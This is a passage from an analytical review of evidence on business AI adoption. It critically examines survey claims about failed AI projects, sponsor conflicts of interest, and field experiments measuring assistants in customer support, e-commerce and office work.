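- *Production* is the industry's word for regular use after a pilot. The shop qualifies once the assistant handles real requests every day, even if it handles them badly.
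- *Time saved* comes to about 2,170 hours a year, a little more than one full-time job.
- *Financial effect* is a change in sales, costs or profit. If the clerk who used to decide refunds moves to work that brings in no extra sales, the shop's sales per employee stay the same. If the clerk leaves and nobody takes over the job, they rise by 2%.

Even the use of AI is hard to measure. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) note in *Firm Data on AI* that recent estimates of adoption differ by more than a factor of ten. A US government survey put it at 18% of businesses in December 2025, while the consulting firm McKinsey estimated that 88% of organisations used AI in at least one business function that year. The researchers' own figure for US firms was 78%, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the paper, *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026). They suggest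 that the estimates vary because of differences in timing, wording, the mix of firms and the people who answer.

### The claim that 95% of companies get no return

The 95% figure comes from Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Divide*. They interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. Their table of progress, as a share of organisations, separates general chatbots from tools that a company builds or buys for a particular task:

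| Stage | General chatbots | Task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Piloted | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |

Out of 100 organisations, 40 never investigated a task-specific tool, 40 investigated one but ran no pilot, 15 ran a pilot that had not succeeded, and 5 succeeded. One in four organisations that piloted a task-specific tool therefore succeeded, compared with four in five of those that piloted a general chatbot.

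The press described this result very differently. The headline of Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) presented the 95% as a failure rate for pilots, although the article itself cautioned that the market had misread the research. BigDATAwire's *MIT Report Flags 95% GenAI Failure Rate, But Critics Say It Oversimplifies* (2025) also described it as the share of pilots that never reach production. Challapally and colleagues contributed to the confusion by mentioning both 95% of organisations with no return and 5% of "integrated AI pilots" that earn millions in their summary.

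The definition of success also changes. The text beside the table defines it as a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit that users or executives noticed, while the appendix defines it as use beyond the pilot phase with measurable performance indicators. A tool in daily use that saved a little time could meet the appendix's definition but not the other.

The study does not state how many organisations the 5% is based on, and it includes a warning that sample sizes vary. If the figure comes from the 52 organisations interviewed, it represents two or three of them. Three successes out of 52 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 16%.

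Challapally and colleagues also write that tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, and tools built internally about 33% of the time. These rates are hard to reconcile with the table, which implies a rate of one in four, lower than both. However, a chart in the same report labels nearly identical figures as percentages of deployments, and they add up to 99%. The 67% and 33% may therefore be each approach's share of the successful tools rather than its success rate.

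The evidence also comes from fairly old systems. The study measured returns six months after a pilot and ended in June 2025, so the pilots it measured must have ended by about December 2024. The study acknowledges that six months may be too short to judge a complex system.

One explanation for the failures is a "learning gap", meaning that most tools do not remember feedback or adapt to a company's way of working. A corporate lawyer whose firm had paid $50,000 for a contract-analysis tool preferred ChatGPT for first drafts. But she did not trust it with sensitive contracts because it forgot clients' preferences and repeated mistakes she had already corrected.

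This is close to blaming poor documentation, because if the refund assistant remembered the manager's correction about one late parcel, it could handle the next one properly even though nobody had updated the policy page. The paper also reports that tools often struggled when they depended on complex internal logic or a company's own rules of thumb. Tools for summarising calls, processing standard forms and writing repetitive code did better.

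But the survey evidence does not single out the learning gap. When participants rated how often they met various obstacles, unwillingness to adopt new tools came first and concerns about output quality came second. Lack of memory was not among the top obstacles listed. Complaints about tools that do not learn came from a separate question about what kept people from using AI in their most important work.

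NANDA, which helped produce the report, also had an interest in this explanation. It is a project at the MIT Media Lab that develops technical standards for AI agents, and the report recommends those standards as part of the solution. *GenAI Fails to Pay Off* (Sukhareva, 2025) points out that the report supports the project's agenda. BigDATAwire adds that the report does not explain how the 95% was calculated, and that it counts pilots with modest benefits as failures.

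Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) quotes a critic, Werbach, who called on the project to release its full data or retract the report. In another response, Sanders objects that the report doesn't give the interviewees' seniority or say whether they had access to financial results. An interviewee without that access may know whether colleagues like a tool, but not whether it has raised profits.

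### Why most executives see little effect

Yotzov and colleagues had a much larger and better-documented sample. Between November 2025 and January 2026, they surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Central banks helped recruit the executives in three of the countries, and Macquarie University ran the Australian survey. The US and UK panels verified their members' identities and did not pay them, which matters because impostors can make up as much as 80% of respondents in paid online surveys of executives. None of the funders, two foundations and research bodies in the US and one in the UK, sells AI.

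Across the four countries, 69% of firms used AI, but 89% of executives reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported none on employment. The average effect on productivity was a gain of 0.29%. If the 89% includes firms that did not use AI, about 16% of those that did reported some effect. An earlier abstract by Yotzov and colleagues gave "over 80%" for both the productivity and employment figures, which is why press accounts differ.

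An effect might not show up in the survey for several reasons. Its definition of AI includes machine learning and image generation, and only 41% of firms used language models to produce text. The executives who answered used AI themselves for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Productivity meant sales per employee, which would not change if the refund shop's clerk had more time for other customers.

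Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 finance executives over roughly the same months and found an average productivity gain of 1.8% in 2025. Duke University and two regional Federal Reserve banks run the main survey they used, and the researchers report no financial conflicts. At least half of the firms in this survey reported no gain, so the result contradicts the finding that nine in ten firms saw none less than it seems to.

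A minority of firms can produce that average. The executives chose from ranges, and the researchers used the midpoint of each range. Suppose that six firms out of ten report no change, three report a gain of 1–5%, which counts as 3%, and one reports a gain of 5–10%, which counts as 7.5%. The average gain is then 1.65%.

The researchers also calculated productivity from the changes in revenue and employment that the same executives attributed to AI. This gave an average gain of only 0.6%. A firm whose staff worked 3% faster would show no gain by this measure if its revenue and staff numbers stayed the same.

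Baslandze and colleagues think the difference between 1.8% and 0.6% reflects better quality and sales that have yet to arrive. The executives may also have overestimated the benefit, as the programmers did in METR's early-2025 trial. The survey cannot separate these explanations.

Revenue-based gains were most closely associated with investing in AI to improve products or customer service, and less with investing to cut costs. Time saved on office tasks may therefore be only part of the benefit that executives see.

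### How 80% can report a return

Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* is far more favourable. In late 2025, Anthropic and the research firm Material surveyed over 500 technical leaders in the United States, and 80% said their investments in agents already delivered measurable returns. Anthropic sells the models that many such agents use. Technical leaders may have chosen or built the agents they were judging, which would give them a reason to call the investment a success.

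The answers could all be accurate and still be consistent with the executives' reports of no effect. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, the median firm had revenue of $46 million and expected to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026. If such a firm earned three times its spending, the $105,000 would be an excellent return but only 0.23% of its revenue. Its finance chief could reasonably answer "little to no change" when asked about the whole company.

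| Survey | Who answered | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challapally and colleagues | Leaders and users at 52 organisations, plus 153 conference attendees | Clear, lasting effect from a task-specific tool | 5% of organisations |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives | Any effect on sales per employee over three years | 11% of executives |
| Baslandze and colleagues | Nearly 750 finance executives | Change in output per worker in 2025 | Average gain of 1.8%, median of zero |
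| Anthropic | Over 500 technical leaders | Measurable return from agents | 80% of organisations |

The Anthropic result is also weak evidence about office work, because about nine in ten of the organisations used AI for coding, and some of those reporting a return may have earned it mainly from that. When asked about other uses, 60% named data analysis and report generation among those with the most impact, and 48% named automating internal processes.

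The leaders' most common obstacles were connecting agents to existing systems (46%), cost (43%), and data access and quality (42%). The last figure supports the view that poor information is a common problem, but that category can include missing permissions and faulty sales databases as well as outdated policy pages.

Usage records don't depend on executives' imperfect memories. Chatterji and colleagues found that the amount of text ChatGPT Enterprise produced for its customers, measured in tokens, grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that had adopted the product by June 2025, it grew nearly fourfold, so new customers explain only part of the increase. Early-career staff sent many more messages than senior employees, which may be another reason executives notice little.

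Chatterji and colleagues did not measure whether this text saved anybody time. Employees who keep returning to a tool probably find it useful, but the amount of text also grows when answers get longer or employees have to repeat a question. Three of the five researchers work at OpenAI, and the other two were its paid contractors.

### Abandoned projects

S&P Global Market Intelligence surveyed over 1,000 people in North America and Europe and found that the proportion of companies that had given up most of their AI projects rose from 17% to 42% within a year (CIO Dive, 2025). The average organisation dropped 46% of its proofs of concept (small trials of whether an idea works) before putting them into regular use.

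A scrapped trial is not always a failure. If a company spends a week testing an assistant for supplier contracts and finds that nobody needs one, it has learned what the trial was meant to show. A rising number of abandoned projects may also mean that companies are trying more ideas, including less promising ones.

The most direct survey evidence about vague goals comes from Hale (2026), *'Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data'*, which reports that more than half of firms have abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals. An unclear project goal is a different problem from a vague task instruction, although both come from somebody failing to decide or state what they want. If the shop's owner launches an "AI project" without knowing what problem it should solve, rewording "clear the refund queue" would not fix that.

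Counting the firms that abandoned a project also makes abandonment look more common than counting the abandoned projects would. Suppose each firm runs five projects, and each project has a 20% chance of being abandoned, independently of the others. About 67% of firms will then abandon at least one, even though 80% of projects continue.

### Gartner's findings and forecasts

Writers often quote figures from Gartner, a research and advisory firm, without separating its findings from its predictions. One finding, from a survey of 1,303 respondents, is that only 22% of organisations had expanded AI across several business units or took an "AI-first" approach (Kitson, 2026, *International report shows only a quarter of companies are scaling AI successfully*). This measure is demanding, since a company that used AI very profitably in one department would not qualify.

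Gartner's *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail* reports as a finding that companies had abandoned at least half of generative AI projects after a proof of concept by the end of the previous year. The article mentions an analysis of "hundreds" of implementations but gives no exact sample size or method. It blames poor data quality, weak risk controls, rising costs or unclear business value, without giving the share for each. Elsewhere, it names poor choice of projects and lack of business value as the biggest reason for failure.

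Gartner's forecasts are weaker evidence still:

- BigDATAwire lists an earlier headline warning that companies would abandon 30% of generative AI initiatives by 2025.
- Datatonic's *Looking Ahead in 2026*, a vendor's press release, cites a prediction that companies will cancel 40% of projects involving agents by 2027.
- State of AI's *AI failure pattern library* cites a prediction that organisations will abandon 60% of AI projects that lack "AI-ready data" through 2026.

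The last forecast comes closest to identifying documentation as a cause of failure, but it applies only to projects with inadequate data. If half of all projects lacked adequate data, the forecast would mean that failed projects in that group made up 30% of all projects. Showing that data made the difference would also require a failure rate for projects with good data.

### Obstacles that match the sponsor's product

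Companies that sell remedies for failed AI projects run or fund many of the surveys about those failures. *AI projects stalling because organisations aren't data-ready* (Page, 2026) describes a report by Iron Mountain, an information-management company, in which more than 86% of the companies surveyed had delayed or cancelled AI projects in the previous year because of concerns about data. The figure includes delays of any length, so a company that spent a few extra days correcting its data could count the same as one that cancelled a project.

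Channel Dive reports a survey by Solvd, a firm that advises companies on AI, in which as many as 80% of technology leaders at large US companies attributed failures to a lack of visibility or oversight. Large majorities in the two surveys named different main problems, and each sponsor can help solve the problem its own survey identified.

A survey's definition of failure can also make its result more dramatic. *Most AI projects stall at pilot stage, survey finds* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the software company Orgvue found that 78% of organisations had seen AI projects "fail or stall". That total combines 35% that reported failures with 43% whose projects were still in a pilot. Some of those pilots may have been going well. Orgvue's *92% of organizations have invested in AI* describes the company's product as a platform for redesigning organisations and their workforces.

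Surveys by organizations without such a clear product to promote tend to emphasize data less. Respondents to the S&P Global survey named cost, privacy and security as the top obstacles. In a separate report, S&P Global (2025) lists skills shortages, a lack of targeted uses, rejection by users and poor accuracy.

Baslandze and colleagues asked firms that had not invested in AI why they hadn't. The most common reason was that the technology was immature (42%), followed by an untrained workforce and privacy concerns (36% each). Only 11% cited a lack of data. But these firms may not know how bad their documents are, because the gaps often show up only when someone tries to automate the work.

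### How teams keep agents working

In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues report on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, conducted between April and November 2025. Their main results cover the 20 teams and the 86 survey responses about agents in production or in pilots with real users. Because the researchers chose these systems for having reached that stage, the results cannot show how often projects fail.

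Teams limited what their agents could do on their own. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams also fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval can decide how to carry out each task, but not which tasks to do. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks.

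A fixed sequence of steps is a task specification that engineers write once and reuse for every case, so the agent depends less on each user's wording. It also limits how far an early mistake can spread. Some teams gave agents read-only access to data. Some released them to employees before customers, because employees could catch errors more easily.

Checking still depended heavily on people. Of the 31 survey respondents who described their checking methods, 74% used human reviewers and 52% used another language model as a judge, often alongside people. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no set of test cases with expected answers. Of the five that had one, four built it from existing material such as logs and support tickets, and the fifth had experts write the answers from scratch.

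Coding agents were a rare exception because compilers and tests could check their work quickly. The insurance agent got feedback only when a patient's approval was delayed or the organisation lost money. This contrast supports the idea that software work is easier to check. So do the survey responses that rank reliability and related technical performance as the top challenge.

The teams' accounts of success deserve some caution. Interviewees said agents that took minutes still worked ten times faster than people, but only 39% of the survey respondents had compared their agent with existing software or human work, and 26% said no meaningful comparison existed. The study also cannot show that short, fixed procedures made these agents succeed, because Pan and colleagues did not study a comparison group of teams whose agents failed. Those teams may have used the same procedures.

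## Deployments whose effects were measured

Some companies have compared staff or customers who had a language model with others who did not. The largest of these studies come from customer support and online retail, where firms already record every chat and sale.

### Support staff with and without an assistant

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 people who answered technical questions for a large software firm. Most worked in the Philippines, and their customers were small businesses in the United States. Support chats averaged about 40 minutes, much of it spent finding out what was wrong.

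The firm gave some of these workers an assistant built on one of OpenAI's GPT models. During chats, it suggested replies and links to the firm's internal technical documentation. Only the workers saw the suggestions, and they could send, edit or ignore them.

The firm introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Each worker first had to take a three-hour course that only two people taught, so members of the same team got access at different times. This let the researchers use a method called *difference-in-differences*. Suppose a worker solves 2.0 problems an hour before getting the assistant and 2.5 after, while colleagues without it go from 2.0 to 2.2 over the same months. The method attributes 0.3 of the increase to the assistant, because the other 0.2 would probably have happened anyway.

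The actual estimate was also an increase of 0.3 problems solved per hour, or 15% over an average of about 2. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, and workers handled more of them at once. Customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved hardly changed.

Managers chose who went first, so the groups may have differed in ways the method cannot correct for. For example, a manager could have picked people who were about to improve anyway. However, the firm had also run a small pilot with 22 randomly selected workers, and their gains were similar.

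The effect differed greatly between workers. The least skilled fifth solved 36% more problems an hour, while the most skilled fifth solved no more than before, and their solution rate and customer ratings fell slightly. Workers who had the assistant and two months' experience did as well as workers without it who had more than six months' experience.

### Past chats as training-style examples

The assistant's developer had trained the model further on the firm's own chats. Labels on the chats recorded whether the worker solved the problem, how long it took, and whether the firm rated that worker a top performer. The archive therefore supplied examples like those used in training, and the recorded outcomes provided a rough way to check whether a chat had gone well.

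The model probably learned some tacit knowledge. The best workers tended to ask more questions before settling on a diagnosis, and they knew how to calm a frustrated customer. Nobody had to write these habits down as rules. After the assistant was introduced, the similarity between the language of the least and most skilled workers rose from 0.55 to 0.61, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because the topics of the chats may also have changed.

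Workers also seem to have learned from the suggestions. When the assistant broke down, which sometimes happened for minutes or hours, people who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. This was true of workers who had followed its suggestions closely from the start, but not of those who had often ignored them.

The study supports the idea that models do well where good examples exist. It also counts against the strict version of the documentation argument, that a company must write down its experts' knowledge before a model can use it. A large archive of labelled chats supplied some of that knowledge.

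However, the study does not show that the firm could have managed without manuals. The assistant linked to them, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not measure how much of the gain came from the links rather than the suggested replies. The system also made no suggestions when it had too few examples of a situation, and 30–40% of chats received none even when it was working normally.

The benefit varied with how often a problem came up. Chats about the most common topics, such as payroll and passwords, became about 10% shorter, compared with 14% for moderately rare topics and 11% for the rarest. According to the researchers, the model helped less with common problems because staff already knew how to solve them, and less with the rarest because its training data contained few examples of them.

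Workers in this deployment could check suggestions quickly, because a person who already understands the conversation can judge a two-line reply in seconds. They followed only 38% of the suggestions on average, and they could supply whatever the model lacked. The 15% gain is therefore weak evidence of how well an assistant would decide refunds on its own.

### A smaller effect at Alibaba

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with a similar assistant at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. For four weeks in early 2024, the company gave the assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 support workers, all with less than a year in the job. Two of the six researchers work for Alibaba.

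The conditions were close to ideal because the workers handled a narrow set of problems with orders, such as returns, refunds and exchanges, and everyone in the experiment could see a customer's order history and search a library of standard procedures and ready-made replies. The assistant, which the company had trained on past chats and order details, suggested what the problem was and what to do next.

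Workers with access to the assistant identified the customer's problem 7.9% faster, but their chats were only 1.1% shorter, a saving of about five seconds on an average of nearly eight minutes. Customers' ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. Customers came back with the same problem within three days after 38% of chats, and the assistant had no measurable effect on that rate.

These averages include people who had the assistant but did not use it. On a typical day, a worker used its suggestions in about 29% of chats. If having the assistant makes a difference only when workers use it, the effect of using it in every chat is roughly 7.9% divided by 0.29, or 27%. The study's estimate is 27.6% for the time taken to identify the problem, but only 4.1% for the whole chat.

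The effect was small partly because there was little time to save. Alibaba's workers took an average of 36 seconds to identify the problem, whereas diagnosis took up much of a 40-minute chat at the software firm. Alibaba's workers may also have already had access to much of the assistant's information through the library.

Workers' limited authority also restricted how much the assistant could help. Ni and colleagues point out that standard procedures determined what workers could offer, and the assistant did not change those procedures. If the rules exclude a customer's claim, a faster and more polite refusal does not solve the customer's problem, and better documents would not have solved it either.

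The assistant led customers to send shorter messages and fewer pictures, and more often to just confirm what the worker had said. It may be easier for a customer to confirm a good guess than to explain a problem from the beginning, so suggesting a diagnosis can help clarify the problem.

As at the software firm, the weakest workers gained the most. Access raised the ratings of the lowest-rated fifth by 0.81 points but lowered those of the highest-rated fifth by 0.28. Customers served by this top group were also slightly more likely to return with the same problem.

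Bad suggestions do not seem to explain the decline. The assistant's diagnosis agreed with the worker's final record about as often for the top group as for the bottom one, and the top group used the assistant less. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted the best workers' routines. They estimate that using it led these workers to spend about 27% more time away from a customer while dealing with others, although the evidence for this figure is fairly weak. These workers also became slower to reply.

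### Seven uses on one shopping platform

Firms are hard to compare because they differ in many ways besides their documents. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem by comparing seven uses of generative AI on one large international shopping platform. The same technical team built all seven between 2023 and 2024. In each experiment, the platform randomly assigned customers, or in one case products, to the old or new version.

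| Use | What the comparison group had | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | An automatic message that no help was available | Sales up 16.3% |
| Interpreting searches in Arabic, Japanese and Polish | Basic translation | Sales up 2.9% |
| Product descriptions in five languages | Human-written descriptions, where they existed | Sales up 2.1% |
| Marketing messages sent to phones | Messages written by staff | Sales up 1.6%, not statistically significant |
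| Titles for Google adverts | Sellers' own titles | Sales down 4.5%, not statistically significant |
| Contesting chargebacks | Outsourced workers | Success rate up 15% |
| Translating live support chats | Staff who answered in English | Customer satisfaction up 5.2% |

The main measure was how much each customer spent. A chatbot could raise sales by misleading people, so the researchers also looked at returns over the following year and customers' reviews. Neither got worse in the four experiments for which they had these data. The platform did not share the chatbot's conversations, so the researchers could not check its answers directly. The last two results in the table are the platform's own estimates, without a test of statistical significance.

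Two of the researchers were consultants to the platform during the project, and a third was an employee. The sales figures leave out the cost of building and running the tools. Fang and colleagues estimated that the four uses that appeared to raise sales together added about $5 in sales per customer a year, only part of which would be profit.

The chatbot's effect was large partly because customers in the comparison group had no service. About 6.0% of them bought something, compared with 7.3% of those who could ask the chatbot. In a further experiment, the chatbot performed about as well as human staff. Customers who had the chatbot, with a person available when needed, spent 11.5% more than those served only by people, though the evidence for that difference is weaker.

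The chatbot succeeded even though written product information was patchy. It answered questions about goods that the platform sold itself, and nearly half of those goods had little or no text description. The vendors usually supplied pictures with a few words of Chinese. The chatbot may have had other product data, but if success strictly depended on good documentation, we would expect a worse result.

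In the product-description experiment, the platform used a model to write missing descriptions for about 45,000 products, and customers who saw them bought slightly more and returned less. A model can therefore be useful where documents are missing, if the facts are available in another form, such as pictures. It couldn't learn a shop's unwritten exception for late parcels this way, because no picture shows it.

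Adverts are the only use for which the researchers suspect that the model lacked suitable training. The developers had not adapted it to advertising, and it tended to omit the keywords that make a product easy to find. Google displayed the new adverts less often, and fewer people clicked on them. But Google may also have ranked them lower because it recognised AI-written text, in which case better training examples might not have helped. Sales also fell, but this could be due to chance.

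The chargeback experiment is closest to office work. A chargeback occurs when a customer asks the bank to reverse a payment. Contesting one requires analysing the claim, collecting evidence and writing a persuasive reply, often in a foreign language. Sellers left more than half of these disputes unanswered. A few outsourced workers took over the neglected cases, but used standard templates for most of them. The AI system had to improve on these workers' replies, and each dispute had a definite result that the platform could count.

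Sales are a less precise check. In the marketing experiment, 13.7 million customers were too few to detect a 1.6% change, because very few of them bought anything on a given day. Judging by the published margin of error, the effect would have needed to be about 6% to be distinguishable from chance. Only about 40% of the customers in the AI group received an AI-written message, which made any effect harder to detect. A platform can use sales to learn whether millions of messages worked on average, but it can learn very little from them about whether a particular message was good.

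### Assistants for general office work

Most office workers do not have one repeated task with a recorded result. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for their more varied work, built into Microsoft's email, document, spreadsheet and meeting programs. It can search the messages and files the user has permission to open. Companies can switch it on without first tidying their documents, so it works with the documents as they are.

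*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. About half received Copilot for six months, and Microsoft's software recorded how everyone spent their time. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft.

Before the experiment, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. In the latest version of the results, people who used Copilot spent two fewer hours a week on email. In an earlier version, the reduction was 1.3 hours averaged over everyone with access, and 3.6 hours for those who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks.

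Dillon and colleagues found no change in the amount or mix of work that people did. Time in meetings stayed the same, although people used Copilot most in meetings. They suggest that workers can change their own email habits but need their colleagues' agreement to change meetings. The typical participant had only one close colleague with access.

Another possibility is that email suits a model better because the messages themselves contain much of the necessary context. The experiment cannot test this, since the researchers could not see the content of anyone's work or measure its quality.

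Copilot use varied widely between firms. Workers with access used it in 6% of weeks at one firm and 75% at another. A worker's firm predicted use better than their industry or previous work habits did. The researchers mention training and management as likely causes, and the quality of a firm's documents could also be part of the reason.

The UK government gave 20,000 employees licences in its own pilot in late 2024, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*. *UK Government Trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot Shows Promising Productivity Gains* (Werner, 2025) reports that participants estimated an average saving of 26 minutes a day. That would be about 6% of a seven-and-a-half-hour day. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) describes a Danish study of 11 occupations that found a smaller self-reported saving from chatbots, 2.8% of working hours.

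In *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), the Department for Business and Trade examined its trial of 1,000 licences, most of which went to volunteers. In 300 diaries, staff recorded each task they had used Copilot for and estimated how long the task would have taken without it.

The evaluators corrected these estimates for wasted work. If someone spent an hour making a picture that nobody used, or that they would not otherwise have made, the hour counted as a loss. The correction reduced the average saving on data analysis from 2.0 hours per task to 0.6. For images, a saving of 1.5 hours became a loss of 0.5 hours. Drafting documents still saved 1.3 hours, summarising meetings saved 0.7, and writing an email saved 0.2.

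The evaluators also watched 11 people do short tasks, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst marked the results without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5.0 |
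| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

With so few people, one weak participant could account for a large gap. The Excel result is still a reason for caution about the diaries, in which staff had reported that Copilot saved them time on data analysis. Because a short test exercise needs little private knowledge of the department, the poor spreadsheets and slides suggest weaknesses in the tool at the time more than missing documents.

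Interviews suggested that context mattered in some jobs. Staff in human resources and communications found Copilot more useful than those in legal and policy roles, who needed more background knowledge and closer attention to detail. One person who worked with legal texts said "it's important that every word is right". The difficulty there comes partly from the time needed to check Copilot's output, as well as from missing context.

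Some legal work is suitable, however. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* also describes a trial in which two AI systems, one that retrieved legal documents and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, improved the quality of work on most legal tasks. Both systems helped, which suggests that general ability can be enough for some legal tasks.

The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time saved with Copilot led to higher productivity, but it had not designed the pilot to measure this and collected little data on it. Six colleagues without Copilot noticed no improvement in the work of those who had it. Some users spent the extra time on strategy or training, and others took a lunchtime walk. Such benefits may be real, but a company would struggle to detect them in its financial results.

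### Comparing the deployments

*AI and jobs*, a 2025 review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, suggests that these results are fairly typical. It reports productivity gains of roughly 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in field experiments. The review classifies tasks by how much knowledge and context they require, how clear the goal is, and how much they depend on other tasks. More than 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks. Researchers therefore have less evidence about complex or vaguely defined tasks, where deployments should struggle most if the documentation argument is right.

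Public failures such as *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, where the cause of the chatbot's error is unknown, do not fill this gap.

The measured cases partly fit the explanation. The software firm had labelled examples, a clear goal and an easy way for people to check the output, and recorded a substantial gain. Copilot had none of these in such a convenient form, and researchers found time savings without a measurable increase in output.

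The size of a gain also depends on what the company did before it deployed the model. Alibaba had good procedures and many examples but gained little, perhaps because its staff already had the same information. The shopping platform gained most where it had previously offered no service. A company with poor documents may gain more from a model than a well-organised company would, if the model finds answers that staff could not.

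None of these studies changed the quality of the documents or instructions while keeping everything else the same, so the table below shows which conditions went with which results, but not which conditions caused them.

| Deployment | Documents and examples | Clarity of the task | How people checked the output | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical support at a software firm | Internal manuals and many chats labelled by outcome | Clear: solve the customer's problem | A worker approved each message, and the firm recorded solved problems | 15% more problems solved per hour |
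| Order support at Alibaba | Standard procedures, a reply library and past chats | Clear and narrow | A worker approved each message, and the firm tracked ratings and repeat contacts | Chats 1.1% shorter, with no change in repeat contacts |
| Chatbot for shoppers | Patchy product descriptions, perhaps with other data | Clear goal, varied questions | No person approved the answers, but researchers tracked sales, returns and reviews | Sales 16.3% higher than with no service |
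| Titles for Google adverts | Sellers' titles, but no special training on adverts | Clear | Researchers counted views, clicks and sales | No significant change in sales |
| Contesting chargebacks | Unclear | Clear: win the dispute | The platform counted successful defences | Success rate 15% higher |
| Copilot at 66 firms | Whatever messages and files each worker could open | Each worker chose the tasks | Each worker judged the output | Two fewer hours of email a week for users, with no detected change in the amount of work |
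| Copilot at the Department for Business and Trade | Whatever messages and files each worker could open | Each worker chose the tasks | Each worker judged the output, and evaluators marked a few test tasks | Self-reported time savings, with no robust evidence of higher productivity |

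## Whether documents and specifications are the main obstacle

Anthropic can observe many more deployments than a study of one company can, because businesses connect their own software to its Claude models through an *API*, an interface that lets a program send text to a model and receive a reply. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) used this traffic to argue that access to information may limit complex deployments more than the model's ability does. Among studies of real business use, theirs makes the most direct case for the documentation argument.

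### Input and output lengths

Appel and colleagues begin with two examples of work Claude might do. To reorganise part of a large program, Claude may have to read all the code, which a company usually keeps in one repository. To plan a sales strategy for an important customer, it may need the company's sales records as well as things that account managers and outside contacts know but haven't written down.

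To see whether complex work needs more information in general, they compared the length of what companies sent with the length of what Claude wrote:

1. They sampled a million exchanges from August 2025 and matched them to about 2,050 tasks in O*NET, a US government catalogue of what people do in each occupation.
2. For each task, they averaged the length of the inputs (instructions, files and other data) and the length of the outputs.
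3. They divided each figure by the average across all tasks, so a score of 1.5 means 50% longer than average.
4. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the two scores.

The slope of the line was 0.38. On average, a task with 1% longer inputs had 0.38% longer outputs, and a task with inputs twice as long had outputs about 30% longer.

The argument depends on the assumptions that a long output is a sign of a complex task and that customers send only the information a task needs, because they pay for every token. If both hold, complex tasks need a lot of information, and a company that cannot collect it will struggle with them.

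### Problems with the inference

Length is a crude measure of both complexity and context. A long translation can be easy, and a hard decision about whether to sign a contract may take one word to state. The input also includes the material Claude has to work on. If the refund shop asks for summaries of a 4-page complaint and a 40-page one, the second input and summary will probably both be longer, but neither task requires any knowledge of the shop. Some records come from the middle of a conversation, where the input can include earlier messages.

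Another finding in the same report casts some doubt on the assumption about price. Among otherwise similar tasks, those that cost 1% more were only 0.29% less common, which suggests that customers care little about the price. They may still trim their inputs, but the incentive looks weak.

Appel and colleagues also write that complex tasks need disproportionately more context, but tasks with outputs twice as long had inputs only about 70% longer. This estimate uses the slope for predicting input from output. In a straight-line fit, the slopes in the two directions multiply to give the share of variation explained. Input length accounted for only 29% of the variation in output length, so the slope for predicting input from output is 0.294 ÷ 0.382, or 0.77. Reversing the fitted line, which predicts output from input, would seem to show that input must grow about sixfold for output to double,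 but the line cannot simply be reversed when the points are widely scattered.

More fundamentally, the sample contains only tasks that companies did give to Claude. A shop that abandoned its assistant because nobody could find the refund rules would be missing from it. The analysis also did not measure the quality of the outputs. We can infer from long inputs that companies with plenty of information use it, but not how many others failed for lack of it. Anthropic also sells the model, so it has an interest in finding that the model is not what holds its customers back.

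The 0.38 figure is therefore compatible with an information bottleneck but is not strong evidence of one. The experiments that gave models the right document or withheld it are better evidence that models need information. Neither kind of study measures how often missing information stops a company's deployment.

### Later evidence from Anthropic

In January, Anthropic (2026) had Claude judge whether it had succeeded at a sample of tasks from the previous November. By its own assessment, Claude succeeded in 49% of API exchanges and 67% of conversations in the Claude app. Anthropic suggests the app's rate is higher because people in a conversation can clarify what they want and correct mistakes, which fits the argument about vague instructions. But app users bring different tasks, and the analysis judged each API exchange separately, even if it was part of a longer job.

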